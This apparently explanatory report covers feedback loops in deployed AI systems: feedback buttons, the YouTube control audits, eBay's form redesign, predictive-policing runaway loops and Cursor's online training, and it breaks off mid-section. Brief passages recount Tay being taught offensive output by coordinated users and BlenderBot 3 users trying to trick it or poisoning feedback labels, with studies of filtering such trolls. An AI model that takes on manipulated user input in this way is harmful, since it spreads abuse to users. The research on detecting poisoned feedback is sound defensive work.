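# Feedback Loops in Deployed AI Systems and Whether Operators Learn from Them

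## What a feedback loop is, who takes part in it and what counts as learning

In a feedback loop, a system's output comes back to it as input and affects what it does next. A thermostat is the textbook example. It switches the heating on, the room warms up, and the higher temperature causes it to switch the heating off. A deployed AI system can also be part of a feedback loop. A chatbot answers a question, the user reacts, and the reaction may or may not lead someone to change the chatbot.

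Operators want such loops because tests before release miss things. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that companies run those tests mostly in controlled settings, that a model can respond differently to the same input at different times, and that real use is far more varied than any test. Some developers therefore argue for releasing models gradually, and several laws now require companies to keep monitoring them after release. Monitoring only produces evidence, and whether anybody learns from it depends on who holds that evidence and what they do with it.

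### The parties and the evidence they produce

The system is the model and the software around it: the instructions it runs under, the databases it looks things up in, and the filters on its output. Users type, speak or click to interact with the system. Affected persons are people the system acts on or near who do not use it, such as a pedestrian in front of a driverless car or an applicant whose form a model scores. The operator is the company or public body that runs the system and can change it.

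Explicit feedback is a judgement a person gives on purpose, such as a star rating, a thumbs-down or a written complaint. Implicit feedback is a judgement the operator infers from behaviour, such as when a user deletes a suggestion or rephrases a question. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a chapter of a guidebook for product designers, and Microsoft's guidance on the same subject both make roughly this distinction.

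Few users give explicit feedback. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers using the company's internal coding assistant. The developers had rated about 200 of about 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites a figure of 1 to 3% for chatbots, but that is a share of users, not turns. The people who do give feedback may also not be typical. Microsoft warns that users with moderate views tend to stay silent.

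Implicit feedback is more plentiful but harder to interpret. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the mood of each developer's next message, on the assumption that a message such as "this doesn't work, fix it now" reflects the quality of the previous answer. This gave a signal in about 8% of turns, thirteen times as many as the buttons did, and nearly all of it was negative. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, their labels matched the model's in 75% of cases. But mood doesn't reliably show whether an answer was correct, since a developer can be pleased with code that is subtly wrong or annoyed by a correct answer they did not understand. Clicks have a similar problem, since people also open things out of passing curiosity or to get rid of them.

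Measured outcomes don't depend on opinion. A lender finds out whether the borrower repaid, and a pharmacy can compare the opening times its chatbot gave with when it actually opened. But outcomes take time to arrive, and the record is often incomplete. The lender, for example, never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

Incident reports describe harm or, under some definitions, a near miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now in use. The public AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has occurred, so an operator could log a near miss under the first definition and ignore it under the second. The same paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported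 38.3% of the incidents. Some harms, particularly those spread thinly over many people, may leave no trace in the operator's logs. The operator then depends on reports from the people affected, who have no thumbs-down button for making them.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the evidence by whether it shows where companies have built a model into their products, how people use those products, or what harm follows. It adds that practices for collecting usage data are inconsistent and rarely follow a common standard.

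### Seven steps from a complaint to a reply

Safety researchers have long treated learning from mishaps as a cycle. *Designing System Reforms* (Goode, Read and colleagues, 2016) describes a version with five stages (reporting, analysis, decision-making, implementation and follow-up) in which a failure at any stage spoils the end result. An AI product needs two more stages, for a total of seven: getting each report to the right people, which is a separate task when thousands arrive through the same button, and replying to the person who sent it.

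In an invented example, a pharmacy chain's chatbot tells a customer that the Mill Road branch opens at eight on Sundays. She arrives at eight to collect her father's tablets and learns from a sign on the door that the branch opens at ten. In the terms above, she is a user, and her father, who misses his morning dose, is an affected person.

1. Collect. She taps thumbs-down and types "Branch was shut, sign says 10". The software stores her comment with the question and the answer. A bare thumbs-down would have told the chain almost nothing.
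2. Route. The comment goes to the employee who is responsible for branch information, and not into a mailbox that the whole web team shares and nobody reads.
3. Interpret. The employee has to find out what went wrong. Perhaps the branch opened late that day, or the customer misread the sign. In fact the chatbot took its answer from an old web page that predates a change of hours.
4. Decide. The chain could correct the page, connect the chatbot to the live timetable, stop it from answering questions about hours, or leave things as they are. Somebody with the authority to choose has to choose.
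5. Change. An engineer connects the chatbot to the timetable.
6. Check the remedy. Over the next few Sundays the employee asks the chatbot about Mill Road in several different wordings and looks through the logs for new complaints about hours. The engineer may have connected the wrong timetable.
7. Tell the person who reported. The customer gets a message: the chatbot had old hours for Mill Road, and it now reads the current ones.

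Hospitals have run incident-reporting systems for decades, and their experience suggests that collecting reports is easier than learning from them. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) says that a US hospital typically receives thousands of reports a year, but only 32 to 65% of them, depending on the study, contain anything useful about the working conditions behind the event. Staff interviewed for *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care* said they had a great deal of data on what goes wrong but little time left after the investigation to act on it. *Closing investigations*, a study of the English health service, concludes that rigid timelines can also push staff to close a case rather than learn from it.

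The reply to the reporter at the end of the loop affects how many reports arrive next time. In *Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, which covers public hospitals in South Africa, a junior doctor said there was little motivation to fill in the forms because "we don't even know what happens to them". Seferian and colleagues designed a hospital procedure to address this gap. Nurses help to choose one type of medication error to concentrate on, learn to write fuller reports about it, and afterwards hear what the investigators found and what will change. The nurses in the pilot liked the procedure, but a randomised trial to test whether it makes patients safer was still running when the paper appeared.

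AI companies have less practice. At workshops NIST held in 2025, some participants told Rao and colleagues that they did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a security flaw. One said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Of the seven steps, the first complaint concerns routing, and the second concerns interpretation and every step after it.

### What learning means for each party

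"The system learns from your feedback" can mean several things, and some of them are not learning.

A system learns when a change to its weights, memory or instructions changes its behaviour. The weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Memory is whatever the system stores and consults later, including the pharmacy's timetable. The instructions are the text that the operator places before every conversation. A chatbot that apologises to one customer and then gives the next one the same wrong hour has not learned. Google PAIR notes that a "show less of this" button may only filter what appears on the screen and leave the model unchanged, which confuses and disappoints users who expect it to adapt.

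Users learn when they become better at predicting the system, or when they can see what their report did. The pharmacy's customer might conclude that the chatbot is good on stock and unreliable on hours, which is useful to her even if the chain never fixes anything. What she can learn about her report depends on the reply. Google PAIR compares messages a running app could send, from a bare thank-you, which leaves the user not knowing what will change or when, to a promise that the next recommended run will leave out hills. The more specific message is better only if the next run does leave them out. Affected persons usually see no screen, and learn only if somebody contacts them.

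The standard is higher for an operator, which learns only if the evidence changes a decision and somebody checks the change. Displaying complaint totals on a dashboard does not count as learning, and neither does making a repair that nobody tests. An operator and its model can also learn separately. If a company automatically retrains its model on users' reactions, the model learns, possibly without any employee knowing what it has learned. A company can learn without changing its model, as when it withdraws a faulty feature.

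*Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) defines organisational learning as identifying and correcting errors. The organisational theorist Chris Argyris divided this learning into two kinds. Single-loop learning corrects errors without changing the underlying rule or goal, as when a thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit turns the heat on or off. Double-loop learning also examines whether 68 is the right setting. When the pharmacy corrects the Sunday hours for Mill Road, that is single-loop learning. If it also asks why its chatbot is allowed to answer from web pages that nobody keeps up to date, and changes that rule, that is double-loop learning, and errors at other branches may disappear before anyone reports them.

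Most learning in organisations is single-loop, according to Argyris, and that is often enough to correct a wrong opening time. Difficulties arise when the objective is in doubt, or when a correction would get a person or department into trouble. Argyris advised a large newspaper whose top managers were in conflict and believed that a tighter financial information system would ease it. A year after they installed the system, some errors had gone, but the harder ones remained, hidden within it.

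Part of the explanation is that people close to the work know the particular cases, whereas those at the top manage by abstract figures because they could not absorb thousands of cases. Employees who feel that the figures judge them unfairly may protect themselves by withholding or doctoring information. Management may then tighten control, which can make employees more fearful. Argyris presented this as a possible course of events and supported it with reasoning and anecdote, not counts. Still, it suggests why an operator could have excellent logs and learn little from them, because the people who read the logs may not be free to question the rule that produced the error.

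### Loops that confirm their own errors

The pharmacy's loop is corrective, since evidence of an error leads to a change that reduces the error. In a self-reinforcing loop, the system's outputs shape the data it later learns from, so its errors appear in that data as facts. Engineers call corrective loops negative feedback and self-reinforcing loops positive feedback. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) notes that other fields use the same words for undesirable and desirable results, so "positive feedback" can mean opposite things to different readers.

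One of their examples is speech recognition. Suppose a voice assistant understands native speakers better than others. The others stop using it, so the company's new recordings come only from native speakers and the next version works even worse for everyone else. The company may find this hard to notice because the people it serves badly no longer appear in its data. Hiring and lending have a related gap, because an employer sees the job performance only of the candidates it hired, and a lender sees repayment only from people who got a loan.

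*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models police patrols mathematically. The simplest model has two districts, A and B, and one officer. An urn contains one ball for every crime on record, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn. Nobody records crime in the other district that day.

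Suppose the officer finds a crime on one visit in ten in both districts, and the records happen to start at 60 for A and 40 for B. Over 1,000 days the officer makes about 600 visits to A and 400 to B, adding about 60 records for A and 40 for B. The totals are now about 120 and 80, the same 60:40 split. The new records only repeat the patrol schedule, although they appear to confirm that A has more crime. In any single run the split varies by chance, and Ensign and colleagues show that it settles at a random value whose distribution depends on the starting counts and not on crime.

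If the rates instead differ slightly, at 10% in A and 11% in B, patrolling in proportion to crime would send the officer to B on 11 days out of 21 (52.4%). The table shows average results when A and B start with 50 records each, with the patrol shares updated only once every 1,000 visits to keep the arithmetic short.

| Round | Visits to A and B | New records in A and B | Total records in A and B | B's share of the next patrols |
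|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 and 500 | 50.0 and 55.0 | 100.0 and 105.0 | 51.2% |
| 2 | 488 and 512 | 48.8 and 56.3 | 148.8 and 161.3 | 52.0% |
| 3 | 480 and 520 | 48.0 and 57.2 | 196.8 and 218.6 | 52.6% |

After three rounds, B's share has already passed the correct value, and nothing in the procedure stops it from rising further. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run B gets every patrol. The procedure double-counts because a new record requires both a crime and an officer present to record it. With *n* records and crime rate λ in each district, the chance that the next record comes from B is *n*<sub>B</sub>λ<sub>B</sub> / (*n*<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>λ<sub>B</sub>), but it should be λ<sub>B</sub> / (λ<sub>A</sub> + λ<sub>B</sub>). When the rates are this close, the drift is very slow, and the proof does not establish how long it takes.

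A simulation with figures from Oakland, California, shifted patrols faster. It compared the two regions with the most recorded incidents, which started with 609 and 379 records. Based on estimates of actual drug use, the first region should have received 56.7% of patrols. Each day, the simulation also removed 1% of the old records at random. Over the course of 1,000 simulated days, the model shifted all patrols to the first region.

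Calls from residents reduce the effect, because people can report a crime regardless of where the police are, but do not eliminate it. If calls and patrol discoveries count equally, the formula in the paper gives the first Oakland region about 60% of patrols, still above the correct 56.7%.

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data by discarding records in proportion to patrols. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police drop 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. With 1,000 patrols and a crime rate of 10% in both areas, officers record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, and 9 remain from each after filtering. The urn then receives balls in proportion to crime. Residents' calls don't need to be filtered, since patrols did not generate them. The researchers also filtered the input to a simulated version of PredPol, a commercial program for planning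 patrols, without altering the program, and its forecasts then fluctuated around the correct rates.

All of this assumes that officers discover crime, and residents report it, at the true rate in every district. Ensign and colleagues concede that real records are skewed by area and type of crime, and that their remedy might fail as a result. A column from the American Mathematical Society goes further and argues that adjusting one algorithm cannot solve the basic problem of making predictions from current crime reports.

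A loop through a system's own output can also correct the system's errors. In a simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a recommender initially underestimates one group's interest in a video by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round provides accurate new readings of that interest, and the underestimate shrinks to roughly zero. In the urn model, by contrast, the officer gets no reading from the district that the draw left out.

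## Feedback buttons: an audit of YouTube and a redesign at eBay

Companies usually ask for explicit feedback by putting a button beside the output. People may not press it, or they may press it and find that little changes. For *Does this button work?* (2022), researchers at Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested whether pressing such buttons makes any difference on YouTube. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), Frik, Bernd and colleagues worked with the online marketplace eBay and examined where companies put feedback buttons, what questions the forms behind them include, and what discourages people from giving feedback.

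### An experiment on YouTube's controls

In 2022 a YouTube user had four ways to reject a video. The dislike button was under the video player. "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" were in the three-dot menu on each recommendation. The user could also delete the video from their watch history. YouTube said people could manage their recommendations with these tools, but outsiders could not see how the recommender used them.

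The quantitative part of the audit, an experiment in Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, relied on volunteers who installed a browser extension called RegretsReporter. The software randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. In five of them, it added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The button sent YouTube one of the four signals above in four groups and sent nothing in the fifth, which served as a placebo. The sixth group never saw the button. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the groups probably comes from the signal and not from the kind of people in each group.

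The researchers analysed data from 22,722 volunteers, who received about 568 million recommended videos between December 2021 and June 2022. Mozilla's methods paper, *Quantitative study*, reports that only 6,147 of the volunteers ever rejected a video, so the comparison of the four controls uses only their 30,314 rejections.

To measure the effect, the researchers paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube later recommended to the same person. For example, if someone rejected an anti-vaccine video and was then recommended a cat video, a song and another anti-vaccine video, that would make three pairs. The last pair would count as an unwanted recommendation because the two videos are so similar. Twenty-four research assistants judged the similarity of 44,434 pairs, and a model trained on their judgements estimated it for the rest.

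"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, compared with the group whose button did nothing. Removing videos from the watch history prevented 29%, dislike 12% and "not interested" 11%. Of every 100 unwanted videos a user would otherwise have seen, 88 would still appear after using dislike, and 57 after using the most effective control. These are group averages, so individual results will have varied.

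The percentages come from the pairs that the assistants judged. The researchers had mostly picked these to cover a wide range of predicted similarity, which made unwanted ones more common than in a typical feed. Tubefilter (2022), a news site about online video, reported that 39% of judged pairs were unwanted when the button sent no signal, and 22% after "don't recommend channel". Across all pairs in the placebo group, the model's estimate was only about 2.3%, or 23 in every 1,000. If dislike reduced that rate by 12% as well, the user would see about 20 instead of 23, and few people would notice the difference while scrolling.

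Mozilla's *'Nothing changed'* surveyed 2,757 people who had installed the RegretsReporter extension. Among those who had used YouTube's controls, 39.3% saw no effect on their recommendations, 27.6% saw a change and 23.0% described a mixed result. The sample leans towards dissatisfied users, as Mozilla acknowledges, since people who install a tool for reporting regrets often have a complaint. Their comments still show how the controls disappoint. Almost a quarter of those with mixed results said that unwanted videos went away but later returned. Others said that YouTube mostly respected a block on one channel but then offered them nearly identical videos from another.

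### YouTube's objection and a second audit

YouTube rejected the method. In a statement in The Hill's *Dislike button has little impact on YouTube recommendations* (2022), spokeswoman Elena Hernandez said that the controls let people block a video or a channel, and that YouTube deliberately does not let them filter out whole topics or viewpoints because this could create echo chambers. By that account, the controls have not failed when YouTube recommends a similar video from a different channel. Hernandez also pointed out that the volunteers did not represent YouTube's users, and said that the company's own surveys showed general satisfaction.

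The claim about channels can be checked against the audit's data. In the placebo group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video, compared with about 0.1% after users clicked "don't recommend channel". The button therefore prevented roughly three quarters of the recommendations it was supposed to prevent, which is much better than 43% but does not fully block the channel. Some of the remaining videos may have appeared for innocent reasons, such as the user later searching for the channel and watching something from it. Mozilla could not rule this out but thought it unlikely to explain every case.

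The objection is stronger for "dislike" and "not interested", since neither label promises to remove a topic. The researchers granted that pressing a button once need not suppress a subject forever, and that what people watch afterwards may justify recommending more of it. But the labels also don't tell users that similar videos will keep appearing. The sample limits what anyone can conclude about how many YouTube users are unhappy. It matters less for the comparison between groups, because they all consisted of the same sort of volunteer.

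A second audit produced a different ranking of the controls. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) used 140 scripts to simulate logged-in YouTube users. In August 2022 each script watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, criticism of religion by atheists, the American political left or the political right. It then tried to get rid of the topic by repeating one strategy 40 times, such as pressing "Not interested" on the first video on that topic to appear on the homepage. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations before and after.

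| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented, real users | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage, simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for videos already watched, 30% for recommended videos |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The "Not interested" button went from last place to first. Atheist videos fell from 42% of homepage recommendations to 2%. With five accounts and ten recommendations each, that is a drop from 21 videos out of 50 to one.

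The two audits measured different things, which probably explains much of the gap. Real users sent a signal about a particular video and then went on watching whatever they liked, perhaps including similar videos. The scripts pressed the button repeatedly and did nothing that might suggest an interest in the topic. "Not interested" may work well only when someone presses it repeatedly, which would fit the survey respondents who said their recommendations improved only after long effort. But neither audit varied the number of presses, so this remains a guess.

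Liu and colleagues also found that after the script used "Don't recommend channel", almost none of the remaining videos on the topic came from channels it had blocked, but other channels' videos on the topic still filled 16 to 24% of the homepage. This matches YouTube's description of the button. After the script used "Not interested", videos on the topic from channels it had never rejected filled only 0 to 10% of the homepage. In practice, this button reduced recommendations on the topic, not only those of a particular video or channel.

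No strategy had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a playing video. Mozilla also found the controls weaker there than on the homepage. A user who has removed a topic from their homepage can see it again as soon as they open one video about it.

### What YouTube has changed since

Both audits describe YouTube as it was in 2022. Mozilla asked the company to label each control with its effect, such as "Block future recommendations on this topic", and to give feedback more weight than watch time. YouTube has since changed several controls, mainly on Shorts, its feed of short videos.

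In December 2025 YouTube tested a single thumbs-down on Shorts that merged "Dislike" with "Not interested", according to Android Authority's *YouTube is changing how the Dislike button works on Shorts* (2025). In March 2026 the company published a list of questions and answers about what the controls do, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). The list covers turning off watch history, which PPC Land notes removes all recommendations from the homepage. Later in 2026 YouTube announced that it was retiring the dislike button on Shorts and keeping "Not Interested" and "Don't recommend this channel", which it called more precise.

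A YouTube representative quoted by PPC Land said the company dropped the button because the buttons overlapped, so viewers were unsure which one to use, and the recommender could not determine with certainty what a press meant. If people press dislike for several reasons, neither the operator nor its software can determine which one applies. In terms of the seven steps, YouTube collected plenty of feedback but had a problem interpreting it.

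YouTube has also experimented with a box where users type what they want, such as "show me less MrBeast", according to *New YouTube feature finally removes unwanted videos from your home feed*. This is closer to the control over topics that the survey respondents wanted. It is unclear whether the 2022 audit influenced any of these changes. Having fewer buttons may make it easier to choose the right one, but that alone doesn't make pressing it count for more relative to watch time.

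### Faults in the feedback forms of AI products

A video recommender can respond to an unexplained dislike by showing fewer similar videos. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's paragraph is harder to use, because the paragraph might be false, offensive, badly written or not what the person wanted. To find out which, the company has to ask follow-up questions, and the user may give up at each one.

Microsoft's existing guidelines for human-AI interaction recommend asking for feedback on particular parts of what the system does, during and after use. Google PAIR's existing guidebook recommends telling people what information the company collects with their feedback, what it is for and how they will benefit. Frik and colleagues consider both too general to build from. For example, Microsoft suggests that designers consider how to show users that their feedback has arrived, but does not say which signals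 users understand.

Their own study had three stages. They first inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features in March 2025. Eight had no dedicated way to give feedback, which left 32 to compare, among them ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus and six features from eBay. Next, 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers, lawyers and product managers, assessed 12 of the products. Each employee scored three products on 11 criteria, such as how easy the button was to find and whether the wording was clear. Finally, 13 eBay users tried a clickable prototype of a new feedback tool during video calls. The researchers gave each user an imaginary problem, such as a biased or inaccurate answer, and watched them try to report it.

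Some faults were in the layout. Some products hid the button until the user hovered over the answer or held a finger on it, or put it in a menu where people expect to find settings. Some offered feedback on the web but not on phones. Some sent the form as soon as the user picked a category, with no chance to confirm, and others showed a confirmation so faint that people could not be sure their feedback had gone through.

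Other faults made the feedback ambiguous. When an answer contained both text and a row of recommended products, people disagreed about whether the thumb buttons below it referred to the text, the products or the whole feature. Categories such as "overactive refusal" and "text rendering" make sense to an engineer but not to most customers, and staff could not easily tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". An operator's count for one category may therefore combine responses from people who understood its label differently.

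Some test users also found the thumbs too trivial for serious problems. Those who got an unhelpful answer went straight to thumbs-down, but some who got a harmful answer or hit a technical fault saw it as a vote and looked instead for a report option, a link to customer support or a way to tell the chatbot itself. Several of the products compared had no category for harm or bias, or placed it below the first level of options. Users may therefore be least likely to report the worst outputs through the ordinary feedback channel.

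Most of the products gave no indication of who would read the comment, whether it would change the model for everyone or only for that user, or how much of the conversation the company would receive with it. Where there was a privacy notice, it often appeared only after the user had clicked the thumb, and in some cases after the product had sent the vote.

### A form that people will finish and a company can use

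The recommended design keeps the thumbs because test users recognised them and generally preferred them to stars or a plain text link. It puts them immediately below the output with a label such as "Share feedback", and adds a separate "Report a problem" option for harmful content, bugs and legal concerns. Clicking a thumb opens a short form where the user can select one or more of six to eight categories and write comments. The whole form is optional. Frik and colleagues reason that people who believe they must write something may leave without even submitting the vote.

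Several details came from user tests. People who chose "stereotyping or bias" also chose "offensive or inappropriate", and "unsafe" made them think mainly of physical danger. The researchers therefore merged three categories into two, "offensive or biased" and "inappropriate or harmful". Users doubted that they could recognise a breach of copyright or privacy law, so the new category is called "potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue". The form should also give people a few seconds to withdraw their feedback after sending it, in case they wrote it in anger.

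The company mainly needs feedback that staff can sort. Categories let the software send complaints about offensive content and reports of technical failures to different people. Free text adds detail that a category leaves out, and a record of the session shows what the user asked and what the AI produced. If several features share the same categories, a team can see whether inaccuracy is a bigger problem in one than in another. A list written for a single feature fits that feature's faults better, and most test users who saw one found it more relevant, but it makes features harder to compare and takes more work to analyse.

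When a company trims its list of categories by frequency of use, the researchers advise keeping those for harm and bias even if hardly anyone picks them, because a few reports of a rare but serious fault can matter more than hundreds about tone.

The study focuses much more on what users see on the screen than on what happens to their comments afterwards. The researchers consulted eBay's teams about how they use feedback, but the paper gives little detail and no figures for how many comments staff read, how long a fix takes or how often feedback leads to one. Two of the four authors work for eBay, which funded the research and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information. To reduce the risk of bias, the two outside researchers ran the user tests.

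All the expert assessors came from eBay as well. The reactions of 13 people to imaginary problems can reveal a confusing label, but not how many customers would fill in the form. eBay plans to use a version of the prototype. The study did not measure whether the prototype brings in more or better feedback in real use, or whether any AI feature later improved because of it.

### Why few people press the button

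Nam and colleagues examined logs from Google developers, who rated only 0.6% of turns. About 120 of 6,300 conversations, or 2%, contained at least one rating. On average, there was roughly one rating for every two developers over nine weeks. The researchers attribute this to people having little reason to interrupt their work. When a developer's code has just failed, pressing thumbs-down does not fix it.

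Part of the problem is that giving feedback takes effort. In the YouTube experiment, some volunteers had a one-click "Stop Recommending" button, while one group had only YouTube's own controls, which took at least two clicks from a recommendation. Volunteers with the button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, against about 37 times for those without it. This difference was not statistically significant because the numbers varied so much from person to person, but it became significant when Mozilla left out the heaviest users (50 against 23). The button did not significantly change how much people watched, so YouTube would not obviously have lost anything by making feedback easier.

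Many YouTube users also don't know about some of the controls. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults and weighted the answers to match the country's YouTube users. They estimate that 44% of these users did not know about "Not interested" and 65% did not know about "Don't recommend channel". Nearly everyone knew about the dislike button, which was among the weaker controls in both audits.

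A line such as "your feedback will help improve the model" asks users to do work but, as Frik and colleagues observe, describes a gain for the company. Some of their test users saw value in reporting but doubted that anyone at the company would read what they wrote.

Even if users rate only 0.6% of turns, a product with a million turns a day would collect 6,000 ratings daily. But an operator that uses those ratings to make product decisions, or trains on them as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT, may be adjusting the product to suit the few people who press the feedback buttons.

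### What users learn, and what keeps them reporting

Users who get no clear answer from a system form their own theories about it. In the YouTube survey, people described creating new accounts and watching in private browsing mode. In a follow-up interview, one user described logging out before playing an advertisement that someone had recommended. Survey respondents mentioned deliberately avoiding or ignoring certain videos 224 times. One skipped a video they wanted to see for fear that it would bring politically extreme recommendations. Such habits distort the implicit feedback too, because the log doesn't record interest that users actually had.

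A user can hardly test these theories alone. Mozilla found that recommendations similar to a rejected video became rarer over the weeks, while the effect of the controls stayed about the same. The decline may reflect changing trends on YouTube, or the recommender may gradually give less weight to old interests. Someone who presses dislike and sees less of a topic over two months may credit the button with a change that would have happened anyway.

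Users need at least an acknowledgement of their feedback. All the eBay test users understood that a filled-in thumb meant the company had received their feedback, and most liked a short thank-you message. Several said the message made them think the company would take their comments seriously. They also had more confidence in eBay because the form seemed designed specifically for AI features. These results are encouraging for designers, but the testers were judging a prototype that nobody had yet used to fix anything, and a company that never reads the comments can earn the same trust with a well-made form.

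Users probably won't keep that kind of trust for long if they see no effect. "Eventually it always comes back," one YouTube user wrote of the videos they had tried to remove. On a recommender, the effect can appear in the person's own feed, where they can judge it. With a chatbot, a single vote is usually combined with many others, and any improvement comes later and reaches everyone at once, so users can't connect it with their report unless the company tells them.

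Neither the YouTube audit nor the eBay study tested such a notice. Frik and colleagues advise companies not to promise a personal reply, which is sensible for a product with millions of users, though one of their participants wanted to learn from the thank-you message whether eBay would be in touch. A company could still use the categories that help staff sort complaints to write to everyone who reported the same fault once that fault is fixed. It would have to record who sent each report. When the researchers offered an option to send feedback without a user ID, most participants were not very concerned about being identified, and some preferred to include the ID so that eBay could contact them.

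## A coding assistant retrained on its users' reactions every few hours

A company can also train its model directly on how people react to it, without a feedback form. The makers of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, have described doing this with two models and releasing new versions to users every few hours. Developers had earlier tried to make two public chatbots learn from their users, and both chatbots had users who wanted to teach them the wrong things.

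### Tay and BlenderBot 3

In March 2016 Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. Within hours Tay was repeating offensive remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets by the time Microsoft suspended the account, according to the encyclopedia article *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users. It published its apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), two days after the launch.

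Meta took more precautions with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to American adults in August 2022. Users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and pick a reason for a thumbs-down, such as "off topic" or "rude". A separate program checked both sides of the conversation for unsafe language, and the bot changed the subject when the program detected any. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) mentions Tay as an example of what hostile users can do. The model stayed fixed while people were talking to it. Meta saved the conversations and trained on them later in large batches, which left time to filter them.

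Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that about 30% of participants sent toxic messages or tried to trick the bot. They counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety program flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they admit is fairly arbitrary. People who arrived through a small advertising test before the launch behaved much better than those who came after the press coverage.

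Even sincere feedback was unreliable. Paid reviewers judged 46% of the messages users had marked "inappropriate" to be good replies, along with 53% of those marked "nonsensical". The researchers also trained a model to predict whether reviewers would approve of a reply. It was right 80.7% of the time when trained on 94,428 thumbs ratings from users, and 88.8% when trained on 22,928 labels from reviewers.

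In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested several ways to filter out malicious feedback. They split the labelled messages into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and used it to predict the labels in the part left out. They treated a label as suspect if it disagreed with the prediction. One filter dropped every suspect label. Because trolls tend to be repeat offenders, another first dropped everything from users whose labels were suspect too often, then dropped the remaining suspect labels.

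The researchers used simulated trolls to measure the effect on a model learning to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. The table shows how often the model was wrong.

| Who supplied the labels | No filter | Filter on messages | Filter on users and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful users only | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Half trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| Half "gaslight trolls", who sent only disguised unsafe messages and marked them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% |

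None of the filters did better than ordinary training against the gaslight trolls, and most did worse. Ju and colleagues suspect this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such disguised messages, so the checking model could not learn to recognise them.

Meta's improved version, BlenderBot 3x, combined users' feedback with reviewers' labels, a filter on users and a better safety program. Reviewers rated 94.4% of its replies as good, up from 85.3%. Real users also liked more of its replies (3.47%, up from 2.12%), although the model still produced some nonsense and wandered off topic. In a smaller trial, training directly on users' thumbs ratings brought no significant gain. The ratings became useful once the researchers trained a model to predict them and used it to label the rest of the conversations.

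### Teaching Tab when to stay silent

Cursor's users are programmers with work to finish, so they have less reason to sabotage the product than people who use a chatbot for amusement. A model called Tab predicts their next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. When it shows a suggestion, the programmer can accept it with the Tab key or ignore it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains the model on these reactions. At the time, Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. Programmers give this feedback as they work, so Cursor avoids the shortage of ratings that Google had with its assistant.

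The company wanted to show fewer bad suggestions, because they break a programmer's concentration. A more intelligent model solves only part of this problem, because sometimes the code so far is not enough to predict what the programmer will do next. In those cases, it is best to suggest nothing. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, used a separate small model to identify when to do this. The model calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%.

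Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to change the suggestion model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions, each action receives a numerical reward, and training makes actions with higher rewards more likely. In Cursor's simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing.

Suppose a suggestion has a probability *p* of being accepted. Its average reward is then

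0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is above zero only if *p* is more than 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will show suggestions above that threshold and withhold those below it. At a 40% chance of acceptance, the average reward is 0.15. Out of 100 suggestions, 40 acceptances add 30 points and 60 rejections subtract 15, for a net gain of 15. At a 20% chance, the average is −0.05. Twenty acceptances add 15 points and 80 rejections subtract 20, so the model does better by showing nothing.

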